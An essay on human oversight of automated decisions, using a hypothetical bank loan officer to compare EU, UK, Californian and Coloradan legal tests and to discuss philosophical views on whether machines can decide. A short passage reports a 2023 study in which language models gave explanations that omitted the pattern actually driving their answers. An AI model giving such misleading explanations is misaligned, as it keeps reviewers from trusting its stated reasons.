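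The proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the tool and has the means to test it. But an agency whose unaided staff make many mistakes can carry on without proving anything, while it needs approval to use a tool that might help. The laboratory tests could also mislead, because people who do short online tasks have less knowledge and motivation than professionals. Green himself cites the child-welfare hotline whose staff overruled many of their software's errors.

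His claim that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned is also too strong. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment, assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor whose patient is a Jehovah's Witness knows the patient will refuse one. The program may be excellent for nearly everyone else, and its designers can't anticipate every such exception. A hospital with many such patients would see frequent overrides even if the program and the doctors were good.

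### What is the reviewer for?

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it improves decisions. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers put people into automated processes for at least nine reasons, and that several have nothing to do with accuracy. The table applies their list to the loan officer.

| Purpose | What she would do | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | All five conditions |
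| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down | Practice at working without it |
| Justification | Give applicants reasons | The system's real reasons |
| Dignity | Treat the applicant as a person and not a file | Time to listen to him |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Enough control to make blame fair |
| Standing in | Show that the bank has done something about automation | Only her presence |
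| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |
| Protecting jobs | Remain employed | Only her presence |
| Interface | Enter details and pass on results | Skill with people and the software |

An officer can serve some of these purposes while accepting every recommendation. If the bank employs her to explain refusals, for example, she needs to understand why the computer recommended a refusal but doesn't need the power to overrule it. She would score zero on a test with seeded errors, but that test wouldn't measure how well she explains refusals.

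This does limit Green's test, but it doesn't justify most of the policies he criticises, because they present the reviewer as protection against errors and bias. Crootof and colleagues also accept that people often rubber-stamp decisions, whatever their official purpose. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. An organisation could therefore make a bad decision more acceptable by having a person deliver it, even if that person made up the explanation afterwards, which is very close to what worries Green.

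They recommend that lawmakers state the reviewer's purpose or require organisations to state it. A professional body may say that its members must stay in the process to catch errors, even though it mainly wants to protect their jobs. Once catching errors is the stated purpose, others can ask how many errors the reviewers catch and whether a better algorithm would catch more.

Crootof and colleagues also want regulators to consider the whole system in which a reviewer works, as well as the reviewer. American rules for automatic train-control systems, for example, require designers to allow for an operator's limited memory and capacity to process information. A comparable rule for lending might limit how many files a loan officer can sign in an hour.

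### When open automation is better

If a reviewer has 30 seconds a file and no realistic chance of finding an error, the organisation could drop the review, admit that it has automated the decision, and let people appeal to someone with time to consider their case. (The law attaches its own duties to such decisions.)

Suppose 25 of the bank's 500 recommended refusals are wrong. An officer who spends a minute on each of the 1,000 files works for nearly 17 hours and finds almost no errors. If the bank automates the decisions instead, perhaps 40 per cent of the people it wrongly refused will appeal, along with 10 per cent of the 475 it rightly refused. That makes about 58 appeals, and the officer can spend 17 minutes on each in the same 17 hours. If she recognises 70 per cent of the valid ones, she corrects seven wrongful refusals.

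The other 18 people get nothing. Green objects that a right to human review after the event puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom won't know about the right or have the means to use it. Those who don't appeal may well be the ones who most needed the loan. Nobody appeals against a loan the bank should have refused, so the bank would still need audits to find those mistakes.

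Michigan's experience shows how badly automation can go when people have little real chance to respond. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check and, if it got no answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a member of staff had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the review may not explain the whole difference, but it probably spared some people a false accusation. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The 44 per cent error rate suggests that it also needed a much better way of detecting fraud.

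Open automation is therefore most defensible when a decision follows clear rules, the organisation has shown that the system is accurate, and mistakes are easy for the affected person to notice and easy to reverse. A bank could reasonably automate decisions on small overdrafts if it told customers why it had refused them and suspended charges during an appeal. The same approach would be reckless for the police risk scores in Spain. A woman wrongly rated as low risk may not know about the error, and her attacker may reach her before anyone hears an appeal.

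## Where does the law draw the line?

If a computer alone refuses a loan, the law usually gives the applicant rights they wouldn't have if a person had refused it. The EU, the UK, California and Colorado each have a test for when a person's sign-off means that a decision no longer counts as made by a computer alone. Some tests depend on what the reviewer did, and others on what effect the computer's output had. An Australian court has considered whether a decision needs a mental process, but none of these tests depends on that.

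Two loan officers can get different results under these tests even if each accepts 980 of 1,000 recommendations and overrides 20. One might study all 1,000 files, while the other studies 100 and signs the remaining 900 unread.

### Article 22 in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

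There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A loan decision can be based "solely" on automated processing even if an officer signs it, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply automated results without any actual influence on them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data.

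The careful officer passes this test because she has the authority to refuse a recommendation and reads what she needs to judge it. The hurried officer passes it for 100 files. Her other 900 decisions are probably solely automated, even though she signed them, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions for each.

Courts can disagree about how much a reviewer contributed. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and the drivers sued in Amsterdam. Uber answered that a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases and that two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. A district court accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained what qualifications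 and knowledge the team members had. In litigation involving Ola, a rival company, the Amsterdam courts also treated fraud-likelihood scores and deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions.

The Uber ruling depended on evidence that only the company could provide. A bank in the same position would need more evidence than a list of 1,000 signatures. Its 20 overrides would help only a little, because they show that the officer could disagree but not that she considered the other 980 files.

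### When a score is itself a decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice greatly widened the reach of Article 22. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

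The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that people could otherwise go unprotected, because Article 22 wouldn't cover the score if it counted only as preparation, and might not cover the refusal because a person at the bank was involved. The applicant also couldn't get an explanation from the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

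An Austrian decision of 2025 concerning KSV1870, another credit agency, belongs to the same line of cases.

The judgment set no percentage for how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the loan officer's overrides are split evenly between recommended approvals and recommended refusals, she refused 490 of the 500 applicants the computer recommended refusing, or 98 per cent, which looks like "almost all". But the careful officer might have refused most of the 490 because of the evidence in their files, in which case she agreed with the score very often without drawing on it strongly. The hurried officer didn't read 900 of the files, so she had only the score to draw on for those applicants.

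When an outside agency calculates the score and a bank then refuses the loan, each step can be a decision in the legal sense, and the first can be automated even if the second is not. It is less clear how the judgment applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. The gap that worried the court is narrower in that case, because the applicant can ask the bank how its system works.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 so that it lists when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision, which would make it easier for a bank to justify automating its loan decisions. Courts would still have to decide how to classify the officer's signature, since the word "solely" would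 remain. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, and the present Article 22 applies until a new version takes effect.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, regulates systems more than individual decisions. It puts extra duties on AI for listed high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, look for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A program that sorts loan documents by type could qualify.

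The bank's recommendation system is high-risk because Article 6(3) treats a listed system as high-risk whenever it profiles people, and predicting whether someone will repay a loan from his income and debts is profiling. This applies to both officers' use of the system, even if the careful officer proved that the recommendations had never changed her mind.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Their makers must design them so that the reviewer can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and remain aware of automation bias. The Act names this bias explicitly and emphasises it for systems that give people recommendations. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

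Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard, since warning people about it doesn't reliably stop them from following wrong output. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so the bank could train the hurried officer about automation bias and still give her too little time to overcome it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

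### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

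The new wording puts into statute much of what the European guidelines had already said about token review. The careful officer's involvement is meaningful on almost any reading, but the hurried officer is not meaningfully involved in the 900 files she doesn't read. Her work on the other 100 doesn't change that, because the legal test applies to each decision separately. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has taken this approach to recruitment, where it doesn't count a manager's glance at low-rated applicants as involvement. It published new draft guidance on automated decisions in 2026. Even final guidance wouldn't bind a court, so the meaning of "meaningful" will depend on future cases.

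The bigger change in the UK is that when a decision fails the test, the bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless it relies on especially sensitive data, such as information about health. For an ordinary loan, the bank must tell the applicant about the automated decision and let him comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The government wanted to let organisations automate more while keeping these safeguards.

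A bank therefore has less reason to present an employee's hurried sign-off as a human decision, and more reason to automate the decision openly and let people appeal it.

### Three requirements in California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what human involvement requires. The reviewer must

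- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The careful officer meets all three requirements if the bank has trained her to understand the scores. The hurried officer may well meet the first and third, but she fails the second in the 900 cases where she signs the file unread, so the computer has substantially replaced her in those cases.

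The rules don't require the reviewer to disagree with a minimum number of recommendations. An officer who studied 1,000 files and accepted every recommendation would still count as involved in every decision. The rules also don't require her to be any good at finding errors. Many of the American bail judges who did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it would have met all three requirements. Nor is it specified how much "other information" she has to examine. If a five-page credit history had relevant information on every page, a business could still argue that reading the first page was enough.

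A business covered by California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) must notify people before it uses the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision. It must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Zweifel-Keegan calls the definition of ADMT "a relatively high bar". An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor in it. California's privacy agency dropped that wording in 2025 after businesses objected to the rules' scope and cost.

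Many organisations are exempt from the rules regardless of what their reviewers do. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a company is exempt if it has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and makes no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. California's privacy law also excludes personal data already covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what people tell a bank when they apply for a personal loan. The test is therefore more likely to matter in hiring than in the loan officer's job.

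### "Materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, covers technology whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. It applies if the technology materially influences a consequential decision in one of seven areas, including lending, employment, housing and insurance. The output must be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision.

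Colorado's AI law can apply to a system even when a person reviews its output. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that there is "no categorical human-review exception". It expects the law to cover most outputs, since a business would otherwise have little reason to use the tool. The Act does exclude tools that only summarise, organise, translate or present information for a person to review. A program that put an applicant's payslips in date order would be exempt unless it also used them to rate the applicant as a poor risk.

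The second condition is difficult to apply to the careful officer. Suppose she would have made the recommended decision in 970 of the 1,000 cases without seeing the recommendations. Seeing them changed between 10 and 50 of her decisions, but nobody can tell which ones. If "affects the outcome" means that the applicant would otherwise have got his loan, the law covers very few of her refusals, and an applicant could hardly ever prove that his was one of them. If making a recommendation is enough by itself, the law covers all her refusals.

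### The two standards of August 2026

The Act lets the state's attorney general clarify the phrase by adopting presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August the Colorado Department of Law offered two standards and asked the public which to adopt (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026).

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | its impact is only trifling, trivial or incidental | it is not a substantial factor |
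| If other factors mattered more | This alone does not make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis, if they played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that could rebut the presumption | For example, the reviewer never saw the output, recorded her own judgement first, or decided against it | The reviewer independently examined other substantial information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis |

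Both standards included the presumption that an output had materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the reviewer saw it before or during the process (or the business used it to screen what she saw), and the outcome was consistent with it. All 980 acceptances would meet these conditions, and the 20 overrides would not.

The careful officer sees the recommendation and then studies the file, and the standards would have treated her differently. Under Standard 2, the bank could have rebutted the presumption by showing that she had examined the applicant's income and debts herself and that they supported a refusal. That would have been harder under Standard 1, because seeing the recommendation first could easily have had more than a trifling effect on how she read the file. The bank's best course would have been to hide the recommendation until she had recorded her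 own view. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, also predicted that businesses would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy.

The evidence on influence supported Standard 1 better. Judges in Kentucky had the authority and information to decide for themselves, and a recommendation still changed what many of them did. But asking reviewers to judge first takes time and doesn't reliably improve their decisions.

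### The presumption and the objections to it

The department received more than 60 comments and issued a revised draft on 6 October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). It chose Standard 2 but kept the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice but objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the computer on independent grounds falls under the presumption simply because they agree. Crenshaw thought this penalised accurate tools and reduced the incentive to have a person review their output at all.

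He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. In Dane County, judges' decisions matched the risk assessment's recommendations in 70 per cent of the cases where the judges never saw those recommendations. But a presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence. A refused applicant can't know whether the officer opened the file, but the bank can keep a record of whether he did. The objection would be much stronger if the bank had no way to rebut the presumption.

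Crenshaw also asked the department to exempt tools that only apply a fixed rule that people have set, such as an eligibility threshold, because these tools involve no discretion. The October draft partly met this request by letting a business rebut the presumption with evidence that it consistently applied a hard cut-off. For instance, if a bank refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income, that rule explains the refusal, and the risk score may have had no effect.

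The department adopted the final version on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes its main provisions. A rank, score or recommendation about a person is now presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the business reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) adds that an output may count if a business uses it to narrow the information the reviewer considers, or to decide without meaningful human involvement. A shortlist can therefore bring a hiring round under the law even if the recruiter never sees a score.

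In both accounts, the presumption no longer depends on whether the outcome matched the output. Crenshaw had asked for that condition to be removed, but removing it seems to have broadened the presumption. It now covers all 1,000 of the officer's decisions, including the 20 in which she overrode the computer.

The evidence that can rebut the presumption is mostly about the reviewer. By Staney's account, it includes

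- an independent review of substantial information other than the output;
- the time reasonably necessary for that review;
- the authority to carry it out;
- expertise in the subject; and
- a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The August list did not include time, which matters a great deal in both officers' cases. At ten minutes a file, the careful officer needs about 167 hours for 1,000 files. If the bank's records show that she spent that long, the bank can probably rebut the presumption. The hurried officer's records would show 900 signatures only seconds apart. Her 20 overrides would help the bank with those 20 applicants, but they are poor evidence about the other applicants.

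In a hiring example from the rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because he saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of his review. The employer can't rebut it if he hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

### What the bank owes a refused applicant

The presumption determines only whether the Colorado law covers a decision, not whether the bank discriminated or made a mistake. If the law applies, the bank must give notice that it uses the technology, which it can do with a prominent public statement. After a refusal, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The applicant can ask the bank to correct inaccurate data, though not a score or prediction, and to have a person reconsider the decision.

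The reviewer in this second look must, by definition, have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors. She must also "not default to the system output". Staney reports that the bank has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 to finish the review, and that AI "may not assist" in it. The hurried officer would have to work quite differently on these cases.

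However, the bank must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the adopted rules describe when a company can decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The rules also cover decisions about existing loans, such as how to collect a debt.

In the UK and California, proper human review before a decision keeps that decision outside the rules on automation. In Colorado, it can do so only if the bank can prove that the review was proper. Otherwise, people have a right to human review after they are refused. If the careful officer's overrides are split evenly between approvals and refusals, the officer refuses 500 people, and the bank would need evidence of proper review for the 490 whom the computer had also recommended refusing.

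Colorado also differs from the EU over who is responsible for a score that a lender buys. The SCHUFA judgment means that the agency producing the score can be the one making an automated decision. Colorado's October draft leaves the duties with the business that makes the final decision, even if an outside company runs the technology, though the developer has to supply information about it. Mondaq reports that the department also thinks the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, even though essential government services are among its seven areas. A public job centre that used a program like Poland's would apparently be exempt.

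### The xAI lawsuit

As of early December 2026, Colorado's rules were adopted but not yet final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general must first issue an opinion on them, and they become final 20 days after publication. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 whether or not the rules are final by then.

Enforcement could come later. The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block it. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and not until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Both sides had asked for the order that set these terms, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), so it isn't a sign that the judge doubts the Act. Staney adds that businesses will have 60 days to correct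 a violation.

### Testing the reviewer or the output

The table shows how the tests would probably treat the two officers, assuming that each law covers the bank.

| Test | What it mainly examines | Careful officer | Hurried officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: "solely" automated | The reviewer's work | Human decisions | 900 automated decisions |
| EU: "draws strongly" on a score | The output's effect | Depends on how much weight she gave the score | The score is probably itself a decision in the 900 unread cases |
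| EU AI Act: "materially influencing" | What the system is for | High-risk system | High-risk system |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | The reviewer's work, and how far the decision rests on profiling | Human decisions | 900 automated decisions |
| California: "substantially replace" | The reviewer's work | Human decisions | 900 automated decisions |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | The output's effect, with rebuttal evidence about the reviewer | Presumed covered, but the bank can probably rebut this | Covered in the 900 unread cases |

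Businesses mostly prefer tests of the reviewer's work because they can arrange training, authority and time in advance, and then know which rules apply. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, made this argument in Colorado. It complained that "non-de minimis" was a much lower threshold than California's and that different rules in each state would be hard to follow. AFSA, an association of finance companies, also warned in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) that the law could cover routine risk assessments that federal lending laws already regulate.

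Regulators also have good reason to examine the reviewer's work, because they can do so in a single case. They can find out how long the officer had the file open and whether she had the power to refuse. But a review can achieve nothing even when the officer has time and authority. A bank officer with ten minutes per file and full authority could still follow the computer every time because she feared being blamed for disagreeing.

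A test based on the output's effect can cover that officer, as well as the employer whose ranking removed 980 applicants before a conscientious recruiter began to read. The Court of Justice wanted to close this sort of gap in the SCHUFA case. But influence is hard to observe in a single decision. Researchers needed a randomised trial to measure it in Dane County, and a court hearing one refused applicant's case can't run that kind of experiment.

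Colorado gets around this problem by presuming that the system's output affected the decision and letting the business rebut that with evidence of what the reviewer did. In practice, its test is close to California's, except that Colorado requires the business to prove the review took place, and California doesn't consider how much time the reviewer had.

The cost of reviews partly determines whether this makes them better. To keep the 490 refusals outside the law's scope, the bank would have to pay for about 82 hours of documented reading, at ten minutes a file. Federal law already requires lenders to send refused applicants a notice with reasons, and Colorado accepts that notice if it also contains what the state requires. A bank might well find it cheaper to extend the notice, treat every refusal as covered, and let the officer keep signing. Applicants would then learn that a computer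 had influenced the decision, but nobody would read their files unless they asked.

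## Can only humans make decisions?

Some philosophers and religious leaders argue that a computer can't make a decision at all, however often its output becomes the outcome. Lawmakers can regulate automated decisions without taking a view on this. The argument has five steps:

1. To decide is to settle what to do for reasons.
2. Anyone who decides understands those reasons as reasons.
3. Anyone who decides could have declined to act on them.
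4. A computer selects an output by computation, without understanding reasons or being able to decline them.
5. Therefore, a computer selects outputs but does not decide.

Someone who settles what to do in the way the first three steps describe makes a reasoned free choice. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because the repayments would take 60 per cent of his income. She understands why this counts against the loan, and she could still approve it, perhaps because he will finish paying for his car next month. The bank's computer may recommend a refusal because of the same figure. According to the argument, the figure caused the computer's output but wasn't its reason, because the computer doesn't understand what it means for someone to be unable to pay.

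The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. Even if they are all true, they don't show that *only* humans decide. That would also require people to meet the standard and companies and animals to fail it.

### Aristotle and Aquinas

This account of deciding goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, which analyses *prohairesis*, often translated as deliberate choice. Aristotle calls it a deliberate desire for things in our own power. A person wants some end, such as health, works back through the means to something she can do now, and chooses to do it. In his view, children and animals act voluntarily but don't choose. Adults don't choose what they do on the spur of the moment either.

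Aristotle thinks people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. A computer can be very good at finding the means to an end that someone has given it. In his account, the main obstacle to a machine making choices is therefore desire rather than deliberation, because choice begins with wanting the end.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, added an account of free judgement in his *Summa Theologiae*. A sheep that sees a wolf judges by instinct that it should run away, and can't reach any other conclusion. A person compares several courses of action and could reach different conclusions by reasoning. Elsewhere Aquinas explains that only a being with reason can judge its own judgement.

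Aquinas also considered a case where an animal seems to reason. A hound chasing a stag comes to a place where the path splits in three. It sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had worked out the answer by elimination. Aquinas replies that the order in the hound's behaviour comes from God, who made it, much as the order in a clock's movements comes from its builder, and that neither the hound nor the clock chooses anything.

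The reply extends easily to computers, with programmers in place of the clockmaker. But it explains only where the order came from. Aquinas believed that God made human reason too, and he didn't conclude that people never choose. His argument that a clock doesn't choose therefore depends on the clock's inability to judge its own judgement, and critics of the argument dispute whether computers share that inability.

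### Weizenbaum and Smith

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. He argues that people should not give them these tasks, because a computer would reach even its correct answers on a basis that nobody should accept, since its intelligence would not come from a human life, with its needs and relationships.

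Weizenbaum's view is usually summarised as saying that deciding is a kind of computation that someone can program, whereas choosing comes from judgement and makes us human. Pope Francis later used the two words the other way round, saying that machines choose and humans decide. The two men largely agree about what machines do but differ over what to call it. Weizenbaum's moral objection still stands if the five-step argument fails, because someone can believe that a computer is able to sentence a prisoner and still think that it never should.

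The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives a more detailed account of what machines lack in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do reckoning, or calculating with representations of the world. Judgement, in his sense, also requires commitment to the world itself. Someone with judgement cares whether her representations are true and takes responsibility for getting things right.

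Suppose a payslip gives an applicant's monthly income as $24,000 because someone typed an extra zero. An officer who cares whether the applicant can repay the loan will find the figure odd and check it. A simple program will use it in its calculations, and a better one will flag it as unusual. On Smith's account, flagging it is still reckoning unless it matters to the program whether the figure is true.

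This makes his view difficult to test. If someone counts every improvement in a program's performance as better reckoning, no behaviour could show that the program has judgement. A defender can answer that caring about the truth would make a difference in situations nobody had prepared for, but AI systems have also become better at handling those since 2019. Smith was writing about the methods of his time, and he leaves open whether a different kind of machine could judge.

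### Pope Francis and the Vatican

Pope Francis applied the distinction to AI in a speech to G7 leaders on 14 June 2024 (*Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Vatican, 2024). He wrote that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. He added, "Human beings, however, not only choose, but in their hearts are capable of deciding." He described a decision as more strategic than a choice and linked it to *phronesis*, the Greek term for practical wisdom.

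Francis then warned that decision-making must always be left to people, which is an odd worry if machines can't decide. The most sensible interpretation is that he feared no one would decide at all, and a machine's choice would settle matters that a person should have thought about. His example was a program that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, which judges use when they consider home confinement. He thought this sometimes risked giving the machine the last word "de facto", even though a judge still signs the order. He read only part of the text aloud because of a time limit, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024).

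*Antiqua et Nova*, published by two Vatican departments in January 2025, follows Aquinas in describing two sides of human intelligence. Reason works through a problem step by step, and intellect grasps a truth directly. According to the document, AI can perform sophisticated tasks but can't think, and only a human is truly a moral agent, who exercises freedom in her decisions and accepts their consequences.

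However, the Vatican note doesn't consistently reserve the word "decision" for people. One passage describes AI as "making decisions based on quantitative data and computational logic", and another says that AI can make certain choices autonomously. Its firmest claim is about moral agency. It also says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. That wording alone would leave room for future machines, but the note then ties human understanding to having a body, relationships and a personal history.

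Some of the Vatican's case depends on theology, since the note places the freedom of the will in the soul. Readers who don't believe in souls can still distinguish selecting from deciding, but they need another explanation of why a computer couldn't do both. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, returned to the subject in an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and it appeared ten days later, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

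### Is deciding anything more than selecting?

Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations, would reject the first step of the argument. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he treats a decision as the selection of one course of action from those available, whether or not anyone deliberates. His example is a typist who hits a key by reflex when she sees a letter on the page, which still serves a purpose.

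Simon had practical reasons for defining decisions so broadly. People have limited time, information and ability to calculate, so they rarely compare every option. They usually look for one that is good enough, an approach he later called satisficing. Suppose the loan officer wants repayments to stay below 30 per cent of the applicant's income. She tries a two-year loan, then three years, then four, and stops at the first that meets the limit. A computer can follow the same procedure. If the loan officer is making a decision when she follows it, Simon's followers can fairly ask why the computer isn't.

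A defender of the argument can answer that the officer also knows what the 30 per cent limit is for. If the applicant's rent is about to double, she can see that the limit no longer protects him and use a lower one, while a simple program will go on applying 30 per cent. Simon himself distinguished facts from values and held that facts alone can't establish what an organisation should aim at. On that view, the bank's computer didn't choose the goal of preventing defaults, but most loan officers didn't choose the bank's goals either.

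Simon's definition suits the study of organisations because it lets researchers follow how a choice passes between people, rules and machines. It is less useful to an applicant who wants to know whether anyone considered his circumstances. Simon counts a typist's keystroke as a decision, so his definition also covers an officer who signs by reflex and doesn't distinguish her from one who thinks about the file.

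### Can a computer understand reasons?

Daniel Dennett challenges the idea that understanding reasons requires something hidden behind a system's behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, we can rely on what its designers built it to do, or we can treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals and ask what it would be rational for it to do. The last approach, the intentional stance, works well for a chess computer. An opponent who expects it to defend its queen will usually be right, even if she knows nothing about its circuits.

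For Dennett, having beliefs and goals consists in being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and goals to it. He doesn't think there is a further fact about whether the beliefs are real, and he thinks simple and complex systems differ only in degree. Anyone who has the bank's scoring formula can calculate the score without assuming that the computer wants to avoid defaults, so the formula hardly qualifies. An AI agent that fixes a bug in an online shop is a better candidate, because a developer can predict its next step most easily by asking what would help to fix the bug.

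John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is the best-known reply to views of this kind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. To people outside, the answers look like those of a native speaker, but the man understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics answer that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Philosophers still disagree, so neither the thought experiment nor the intentional stance is conclusive.

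Some evidence also suggests that language models don't always act on the reasons they give. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but their explanations gave other plausible reasons and didn't mention the pattern. These were early models, and the result shows only that their explanations could be unreliable. Something in the models may still have worked like a reason.

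### Companies and AI agents

The philosopher Christian List argues that people already accept decisions by agents that aren't human, such as companies and courts. *Group Agency* (2011), which he wrote with Philip Pettit, explains how a group's conclusion can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose a bank has a three-person committee whose rule is to lend only if the applicant has both enough income and a good repayment record.

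| | Sufficient income? | Good record? | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it lends the money, although two of its three members think it should refuse. The decision belongs to the committee in a way it doesn't belong to most of its members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that groups and AI systems can both be agents if they represent the world, have goals and act on them.

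This is a good objection to the claim that only individual humans decide, but a weaker one to the claim that machines don't, because people supplied every judgement in the table. Each member understood what a good repayment record was and why it mattered. Someone who thinks machines don't decide can accept that groups do, and insist that groups can decide only because they contain people who understand reasons.

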